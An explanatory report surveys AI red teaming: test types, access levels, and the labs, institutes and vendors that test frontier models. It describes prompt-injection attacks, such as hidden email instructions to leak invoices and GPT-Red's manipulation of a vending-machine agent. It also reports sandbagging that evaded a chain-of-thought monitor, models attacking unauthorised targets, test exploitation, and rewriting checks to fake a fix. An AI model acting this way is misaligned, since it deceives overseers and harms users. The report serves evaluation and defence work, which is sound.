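# Who red-teams AI systems: frontier labs, independent institutes and commercial vendors, and what goes untested

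## What AI red teaming covers and who does it

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Armies did it first, and computer security teams took it up later. Companies that build large AI models now do it too, as do government institutes, nonprofits and firms that sell testing. In AI, people also use the phrase loosely for almost any safety test. This causes trouble because two organisations can both say they have red-teamed a model when one spent an afternoon trying to make it swear and the other spent a month measuring whether it could break into a server.

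### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. A red team's job was to think like the opponent and find the weaknesses in a plan before the opponent did. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computers and had teams play the attacker against classified systems.

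*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested red-team exercises for AI technologies in general in 2018, but the practice took off only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following summer, more than 2,000 volunteers at DEF CON, a hacking conference, tried to get the largest language models to produce harmful content. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of high-risk models to share their red-team results with the government (his successor rescinded it).

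The meaning of "red teaming" has shifted more than once. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes testers who still look for security holes but increasingly also provoke the model into hateful, pornographic, biased or wrong answers, on the theory that some user will eventually do so, by accident or on purpose. Participants in a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), acknowledged that red teaming had no best practices. Most of them thought it had to involve adversarial methods, but some practitioners disagree because the term now includes safety tests in which nobody plays an attacker. People also use it interchangeably with "capability elicitation", which means testing a model to learn what it can do.

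AI red teaming is narrower than military red teaming in one respect. A military red team could question the plan itself, including whether to go ahead with it, but Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams mostly test finished systems for bad outputs. Some of that testing doesn't require a team. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) surveys datasets that include AdvBench, a list of 500 adversarial strings that anyone can run against a model.

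Red teaming by any method can prove that a system has a weakness, but not that it has none. A report that finds none is therefore only as useful as its account of what the testers tried. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) proposes that organisers state what they are testing, which threat they have in mind, what vulnerability they hope to find and what would count as success. Answering those questions clears up much of the confusion over the term. The answers differ considerably across the five kinds of test that people now call red teaming or closely associate with it.

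### Five kinds of test

Porter, an invented product, is an assistant that reads its user's email and can write and run code. It consists of a language model and the software around it: a connection to the mailbox, a place to run programs, and a set of permissions.

A capability evaluation measures what the model can do at its best. Testers might give Porter's model the source code of a mail server that contains a flaw and see whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. The hard part is elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A low score reflects the testers' effort as well as the model's ability, so when the model fails, they still have to find out whether it lacked the skill, refused the job, or needed a debugger that nobody gave it.

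If it succeeded, a safeguard test can then check whether refusals, filters and monitoring hold when someone tries to get round them. The tester asks Porter for the same attack, plainly at first and then with jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse (a role-play, say, or a request cut into harmless-looking pieces). Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successful. Even a low rate can leave a model exposed to an attacker who keeps trying. If 3 attempts in 200 work, the rate is 1.5%, but another 200 attempts, if independent, have about a 95% chance of at least one success. CSET suggests testing a guarded and an unguarded version side by side. Without that comparison, testers can't tell a well-defended model from one too weak to do harm, and the next release may be more capable.

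An alignment evaluation looks at what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving its users or gaming its tests. The testers give Porter an ordinary task, perhaps repairing a program that fails its automated checks, and make cheating easy. They then see whether it repairs the program or rewrites the checks so that they pass and tells the user that the bug is gone. Good results are hard to trust because a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research, which specialises in such evaluations, raised this worry about the low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

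An application security test takes the finished product, with its data, tools and permissions. The attacker may never talk to Porter directly. She can instead send the user an email containing a line of white text on a white background that tells the assistant to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. In an attack like this, called a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. Success depends partly on the model and partly on engineering decisions, such as whether Porter can send mail without asking first. CSET points out that red-teaming the language model alone will miss such failures, because they come from its connections to other services. Majumdar and colleagues separate "micro-level" red teaming of the model from "macro-level" red teaming of the whole system, which for them begins with asking whether the problem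 needs AI.

The last kind is interpretability analysis, which studies a model's internal activity to find out how it reaches its outputs. In the case of the program that Porter claimed to have repaired, researchers could record the model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) as it reports success, and compare them with a pattern that has accompanied false statements in other cases. Charnock and colleagues mention "lying" and "honesty" among the internal representations that such tools can reveal. In principle, such a comparison helps determine whether Porter made a mistake or misled its user, which the output alone doesn't show, but the inference is only as strong as the evidence that ties the pattern to lying. Whether to call this red teaming is partly a matter of taste. *STAR* (2024) reserves the term for tests of a model's behaviour and treats "under the hood" evaluations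 as separate, but acknowledges that some red teaming does use a model's internals.

### Grades of access

Which of these tests an outsider can run on Porter depends on what its developer lets them touch.

With black-box access, testers can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. That is enough to find many jailbreaks and make a rough capability evaluation. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so results depend heavily on which prompts they think of. Refusals also limit what testers can learn about capabilities. If Porter's model declines to attack the mail server, a black-box tester has learned little about whether it could.

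Testers can avoid refusals by using a "helpful-only" version, which is the same model without the training that teaches it to refuse harmful requests. They still only send and read text, but a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability.

Permission to fine-tune goes further. The testers train the model on data of their own, perhaps a few thousand worked examples of software attacks, and then measure it again. Charnock and colleagues regard this as a more reliable way to find the upper bound of a capability. They class it as "grey-box" access, together with partial views of the model's workings such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token (a word or piece of a word). For a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

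$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A tester who can see every term on the right can compute the chance of a particular dangerous reply, even one that would appear only once in a million samples.

White-box access means being able to inspect or change a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and its internal activity. Most interpretability work needs full or substantial white-box access. This access also carries the largest security risk, since someone who has it might reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers or having evaluators work on site.

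Access to staff and documents lets outside evaluators examine the company as well as the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) list training records, incident reports, board minutes and interviews among the sources an auditor might want. But in January 2026 they found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and they knew of just one staff interview among the deeper pilots. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have hosted embedded assessments, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes as giving outside evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents.

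Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

These labels are not standard. *Expanding External Access* classes a helpful-only model as black-box access and fine-tuning as grey-box, while Brundage and colleagues put both in a separate class, "outside-the-box". In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a business that runs someone else's model and can read its own logs, prompts and tool calls, but not the weights. A bank that bought Porter would be in that position, as would any security firm it hired. When a developer announces "grey-box testing", it is worth asking for a list of what the testers could do.

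### Three groups of testers

Frontier labs are the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have every level of access to their own models and do most of the testing they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 75 system cards, the reports that labs publish with their models, and classifies 68% of the evaluations in them as internal.

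Independent evaluators are government institutes and nonprofits that test models they did not build. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the main government examples. METR, a nonprofit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio works on biological risks.

Commercial vendors run tests, sell testing software or supply testers, often for businesses that build products on someone else's model. In 2024, Gillespie and colleagues named Noma, HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Mindgard as examples, and observed that smaller companies turn to such firms because having their own red team is expensive.

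The groups also want different things from a test. According to CSET, developers of commercial products may worry about anything from false answers to banned content, while national-security organisations care mostly about society-wide harms, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A vendor's client probably has a narrower concern, such as whether a stranger's email can make Porter leak invoices. All three could truthfully say they had red-teamed the same model, but none of their results could replace the others'.

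In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (2025), Miranda Bogen, who heads the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, describes how her team sorted assessments of AI by scope and independence. Scope runs from exploratory (open-ended probing) through structured (working through a set list of harms) and focused (examining a single harm in depth) to specific (checking one number or claim). Independence is low for the team that built the system, medium for an internal risk team or a contractor with limits on what it may publish, and high for outsiders who may have no contract with the company. A lab's open-ended red teaming before release is broad in scope and low in independence. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is nearly the opposite, since it requires an independent audit of one defined bias metric. Such an audit makes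 companies comparable but is poorly suited to finding a new form of discrimination. Bogen's main caution is that more independent assessors tend to have less access, so the people freest to publish bad findings often cannot see the system's logs.

The distinctions between these groups are not always clear. *FLARE-AI* (2026) classes contractors as "second-party" evaluators, between the developer and the true outsider. Irregular is a commercial security firm, but Brundage and colleagues list it with METR and SecureBio among the specialised evaluators of frontier models. Labs can also act as outside evaluators, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they ran safety assessments on each other's systems.

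The table below is a first approximation. It is based on who has the access each kind of test needs, and on the finding by Brundage and colleagues that outside assessments concentrate on capabilities and, increasingly, on tendencies such as deception. It is not a count of tests, and closer evidence on each group may well change some entries.

| | Capability evaluation | Safeguard test | Alignment evaluation | Application security test | Interpretability analysis |
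|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on their own products | Yes, with full access |
| Independent evaluators | Yes, the largest part of their work | Some | Increasingly | Little | Little, for want of access |
| Commercial vendors | A few specialists, such as Irregular | Yes, mostly with black-box access | Little | Yes, their main business | Little or none |

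## What frontier labs test themselves

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Before deciding to release its model, each company compared it with danger thresholds written in advance, tested versions with and without refusals, and attacked the safeguards.

### Thresholds and the scores behind them

A lab's safety framework defines levels of dangerous capability and the protections each level requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the company's Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it can give a novice meaningful help towards a known threat, and Critical if it can help an expert create a new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws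 in many well-defended systems without human help, or if, given a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, below High in self-improvement, and Critical in cybersecurity, a level none of its earlier models had reached.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates CB-1, which covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which covers new ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 puts the model at CB-1. Anthropic did not think the model could substitute for scarce human expertise, partly because Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. In AI research, Anthropic looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and didn't find one.

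To turn the definition of the High level in biology into scores, OpenAI uses four tests and bases the cut-offs on how well human experts did.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Repairing published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
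| Repairing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The last column counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound on the score. This adjustment changes the result for tacit knowledge. OpenAI concludes that Astra passed three of the four cut-offs, but it passed two on the unadjusted scores. The company calls its High rating precautionary and is considering retiring two of the tests because models may have reached the tests' ceiling.

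The public cyber benchmarks have a similar problem. In ExploitBench, a model must turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra got full marks even at the lowest reasoning setting tested, and OpenAI suspects that memory helped. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) attributes the Critical rating to tests led by experts. OpenAI's staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some debugging tools and up to 64 sub-agents. They supervised for safety and to check the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had an attack that ran code outside the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that their build lacked some of the real product's defences, so they had Astra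 adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

The commercial security firm Irregular also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of the firm's 226 vulnerability challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The lab's own test produced the more alarming result, although people usually suspect labs of understating danger. The two results may be compatible, since the targets differed and the effort probably did too.

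### Checkpoints, refusals and behaviour

Labs have to test checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, because their own staff and automated systems use models long before customers do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that a model evaluation had caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then tightened the rules for its own use of Astra. OpenAI now encrypts checkpoints, monitors all work in which the model uses tools, and requires a new model to pass alignment evaluations before staff get broad access to it. According to Campus Technology, OpenAI also paused reinforcement-learning training of the latest models it planned to deploy for two weeks while it secured its research environments.

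Testing interim checkpoints sometimes exposes a flawed test. In one of OpenAI's biology evaluations, models had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, but were not told that each set of five contained exactly one. Some checkpoints inferred this from a variable in the test environment whose name included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the test.

OpenAI trained a helpful-only version of Astra to test for capabilities that the released model would refuse to show. It ran both versions on three new biology tests for the Critical level, which use unpublished laboratory data. In one, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying a receptor protein from 35 mammals. The helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, against a cut-off of 0.75. On a protein-function test, the helpful-only version scored lower than the ordinary one, at 0.35 against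 0.40. Neither version reached the cut-off on any test that OpenAI reports for both, so refusals were probably not hiding much capability. The cut-offs are uncertain, however. OpenAI chose 0.75 for the coronavirus test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says the number was hard to set.

Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only variant of Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

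Labs also run alignment evaluations, which in practice overlap with their other tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI planted a second, unauthorised target in the test equipment surrounding very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records, with another model simulating the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

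Anthropic's main alignment test is an automated audit across thousands of simulated scenarios. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far and says that Anthropic has extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents.

It is unclear how reassuring this is. In OpenAI's replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor. In a separate simulation run by the UK's AISI, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, which OpenAI's planted-target test gave no reason to expect.

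The card's most worrying result is about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Because Astra was told to sandbag, the result is little evidence of whether it would do so on its own. But a capability score only estimates what a model can do if the model is trying, and the result shows that OpenAI can't always tell whether it is.

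### Attacking the safeguards

OpenAI first tests the model alone, without the filters that surround it in a product. On a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about severe biological harm, Astra refused 98.2% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3%. OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so a low score for Sol was more or less guaranteed. Astra's score is better evidence than the gap between the two, because half the prompts came from an attacking model that was not used to generate Astra's training data.

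Testers then attack the whole system. OpenAI describes its layers of protection as trained refusals, automated filters and later detection of abusive accounts. Some of the filters read the model's internal activity for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. For Astra, the company replayed old jailbreaks, tried systematic variations on them and searched automatically for new ones. One measured part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip, counting only the model under attack. The testers could see Astra's chain of thought and the internal safeguard policies, which customers cannot see. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them.

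Four private red-teaming firms also tried to find jailbreaks, using an interface from OpenAI that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. OpenAI reports that they found none that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden behaviour and leave the model competent enough to be useful, which OpenAI checked with ExploitBench for cyber attacks. So the firms may well have found lesser failures. Similarly, Anthropic's claim that it has found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Opus 5.5 doesn't rule out less severe ones.

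### GPT-Red and automated red teaming

Automated red teaming uses software, often another AI model, to generate attacks. Microsoft's AI Red Team, formed in 2018, built early tools for it. In 2024 the team released PyRIT, an open-source program that sends attack prompts to a system and scores the replies. In January 2025 it published eight lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. The team argued that real attackers seldom need sophisticated mathematics because a well-worded prompt or an ordinary software flaw is enough. In one product, the weak point was an outdated video-processing component. The team thought automation would help testers test more widely, but that people would still have to supply judgement, subject expertise and an understanding of other cultures.

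Eighteen months later OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls and what counts as success. The model might control part of a file, a banner on a web page, a tool's output or the body of an email. If the target were Porter, the imaginary email assistant, GPT-Red could write one incoming message and would succeed if Porter sent the invoices to a stranger. GPT-Red writes an attack, sees how the target responds and tries again.

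OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play, in which it learned to attack a varied group of models while they learned to defend themselves. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Without the second condition, a defender could win by doing nothing. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find new ones. The training used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red in-house because it doesn't want to give attackers the skills it trained into the model.

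To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated a public prompt-injection contest in which humans had attacked GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts or hours each side had, which matters because a machine that can try thousands of variations has an advantage when the contest is scored by the number of scenarios broken.

In the other, more convincing demonstration, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, after practising on a simulation of it. GPT-Red cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

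An early version of GPT-Red also found a new kind of attack, in which the injected text imitates the target model's chain of thought, so the target may treat the attacker's reasoning as its own. The attack worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections overall.

That last figure may flatter GPT-5.6 Sol, which learned from GPT-Red's attacks and so should do well against them. Astra's results allow a rough check. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, which uses GPT-Red, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. Gray Swan, an outside firm, ran 1,810 attacks from its own contests and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. This fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra, just over threefold.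 The two tests measure different things, so I wouldn't rely on the exact ratio, but both show a real improvement, and it is much smaller against attacks that OpenAI didn't write.

GPT-Red also needs someone to define each failure in advance. It can find many ways to make a vending machine give away stock, but it doesn't assess whether an AI agent should set the prices. In *First Take*, a note for the consultancy Gartner, Schmidt and Xu (2026) nonetheless expect this sort of automated testing to become a baseline for companies that sell AI products.

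### The release decision and what the public sees

OpenAI records the results of its safeguard tests in an internal report. A Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on the report, and the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Leadership judged Astra's sufficient for a public launch. Those safeguards also block some cyber work that defenders need to do, so OpenAI plans to give defenders wider access in phases through a separate programme, Daybreak, starting with a limited set of organisations.

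Anthropic has dealt with the same problem by releasing a single model in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Google also restricts its most cyber-capable configuration to vetted defenders, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The version a lab tests therefore increasingly differs from the one its customers can use.

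Labs also save work by comparing a new model with an old one. Anthropic reasoned in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it already sold and had judged to pose very low alignment risk. This is sensible if the earlier judgement was right, but any mistake in it carries over to each later model that a lab clears by comparison.

Labs publish results from their own testing in system cards, including unfavorable ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models it evaluated. The model had also got worse on surveillance and influence operations in longer conversations. OpenAI reported Astra's reduced monitorability on the first page of its card. It has since revised the card to correct health scores affected by a misconfigured test,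 remove a chart and expand its discussion of the limits of the alignment tests.

Google, Meta and xAI have disclosed less about their testing, or disclosed it later. The clearest examples are from 2025, and all three companies have released newer models since. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available that March and published a model card about three weeks later, with little detail on dangerous capabilities. By November it was issuing a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework for Gemini 3 Pro. In its card for Llama 4, Meta named the severe risks it had considered, including weapons and cyber attacks, but gave few results that a reader could check. xAI launched Grok 4 in July without a card and published one in August. A card with little detail doesn't prove that a company did little testing, but outsiders can't tell whether it did more.

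### How much weight the results can bear

Under present arrangements, only a lab can do some of this work. Outsiders can't examine early checkpoints, replay staff records or use GPT-Red in training the next model. The lab can also study the model's internal activity at any stage and fix a flaw on the day it finds one.

But the lab also wants to sell the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its *Announcements* page shows that it launched the roadshow for its stock-market flotation the next day. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company said high-stakes risks from misalignment remained low and Fable 5.2's safeguards were as robust as before, with fewer unnecessary blocks. These claims may all be true, but they would appeal to investors whether or not they were.

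A lab also writes the thresholds it has to meet. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards on his blog as thezvi, accuses Anthropic of moving one. A model used to reach the threshold for new biological weapons if it could significantly help people trying to make them. Now it has to be able to substitute for scarce, world-leading expertise, which is harder. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in the policy itself. His complaint applies directly to Opus 5.5, which Anthropic kept below CB-2 because it judged that the model couldn't substitute for such experts. The new definition may be better, since one that counts any significant help might cover a good search engine, but it is still reasonable to be uneasy that the company being measured made the change. Months earlier, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz had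 agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but warned that the process behind such decisions was "breaking down".

Even honest testers have blind spots, so in the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each ran its own alignment and safety tests through the other's developer interface, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, though it thought OpenAI's o3 was at least as well aligned as Claude. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and got more wrong. Each company learned something it hadn't learned from its own testing, but both are frontier labs with similar methods and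 commercial interests, so they could easily miss the same things. Those models are now several generations old, and both companies have since hosted embedded assessments.

Labs argue that they should rely mainly on their own testing because outsiders lack context and speed, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI says that its private red-teaming firms do better after working on several launches, because they come to know its policies and safeguards. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, two of them with visible chain of thought, and believed that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. AISI ran out of time for its tests of whether monitors could catch Astra acting as an agent. However, OpenAI decided both when outsiders got the model and when to release it.

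## What government institutes and nonprofit evaluators test before release

A few government institutes and a small group of specialist organisations, mostly nonprofits, test frontier models before release. Nearly all of them work by invitation. They can refuse a lab's terms, but they usually have no right to access the model, and their findings depend heavily on which version they get and for how long.

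### The government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most money. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, it got £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026. AISI listed more than 100 technical staff in the middle of the year.

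The government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025, when it also narrowed the institute's job. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*, AISI now studies the most serious risks and does not work on bias or freedom of speech. It measures how much models can help with cyber attacks and with chemical and biological weapons, and tries to break the safeguards meant to prevent that help. AISI has unusually close ties to people who deal with real attackers, as it works with the National Cyber Security Centre and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

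AISI can't compel labs to hand over models, so it relies on voluntary agreements with companies, most of them American. That reliance began to look risky in September 2026, when the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. AISI itself wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. In October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also quotes him saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

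The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency within the Commerce Department. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. Mint's figure of £66 million for AISI would put the funding ratio closer to nine. A bill that the House science committee approved in June would establish CAISI in law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

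In May 2026 CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had held since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers often give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and a task force brings in specialists from across government.

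The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is probably the most important thing a government can add. If a model gives advice about a nuclear weapon, someone has to judge whether the advice would work, and the people who know aren't allowed to tell a lab or a nonprofit.

However, CAISI has had several setbacks this year. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral to the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although it had apparently tested one of them days earlier. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported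 in September that the White House had not published it.

By November CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). As a result, outsiders can't check its tests, which may still be good, and anyone who sees a favourable result has to wonder who approved it.

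Unlike the other two, the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can require a company to give it access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. The AI Act gives it this power and also lets it appoint outside experts to do the work. For weapons risks, the Commission has hired a consortium led by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. Over three years, SecureBio and the other members will supply tests of whether AI gives more people access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio is contributing existing tests, including one that it also runs on OpenAI's models before release. Reusing that test saves effort, but any blind spot in it will carry over to the regulator's evaluation.

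### The nonprofits and their specialities

Andrew Freedman estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies. Most evaluators specialise.

METR includes AI research in its tests of autonomy and has started to examine the labs' own reasoning. Brundage and colleagues count its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits of a frontier lab to reach even the lowest level of their scale. When METR assessed GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, it took into account private information from OpenAI about the capabilities the company expected in future models.

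Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. The Frontier Model Forum, a body that leading AI companies set up to share safety practices, cites METR and Apollo as examples of outsiders whose methods differ from those developers typically use.

SecureBio, the biology specialist, tripled its AI team's headcount in 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *SecureBio AI*). It has been moving from testing whether a model knows biology towards testing whether the model makes harmful work easier to do.

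Transluce builds tools for studying how models behave. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group whose standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Redwood Research studies how people might lose control of AI systems. NPR describes Transluce, Redwood, METR and SecureBio as nonprofits. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it was very hard to know whether test results held outside the test setting. But he thought there was "pretty strong evidence" that when current models cheat on a task, they aren't doing it for some long-term goal beyond it.

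### One engagement, from terms to report

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is a fairly typical pre-release engagement, and better documented than most.

SecureBio has since published the terms on which it does this work. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It sometimes takes money to cover its costs, but the payment never depends on the result. It chooses its own methods and writes its own report. The developer sees the report in advance and can flag confidential business information for removal, but cannot cut unfavourable findings. SecureBio withholds anything that might help someone do harm, and tells readers whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

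OpenAI gave SecureBio access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, a period that included six weekdays and Easter. OpenAI switched off the external filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, but the checkpoints could still refuse to answer them.

SecureBio first gave the later checkpoint four written tests. On the best known, 322 questions about practical virology and troubleshooting experiments, it scored 52.0%, the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It beat the human experts on all four tests, apart from one specialist who had answered only two questions. On a set of 96 questions about very rare knowledge, it scored 53.2%, while the older GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 63.2%. But SecureBio's comparison excludes refused questions, and GPT-5.2 Pro had refused about 16% of the set, so its score would be inflated if it tended to refuse the harder questions.

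The next tests gave the model software tools and a multi-step job. In a set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its ability. The model would say it couldn't help and offer a harmless alternative, then reveal part of the original answer while describing the alternative. On one task it refused in every run and still scored points, so a tester who counted only refusals would have thought the safeguard was working.

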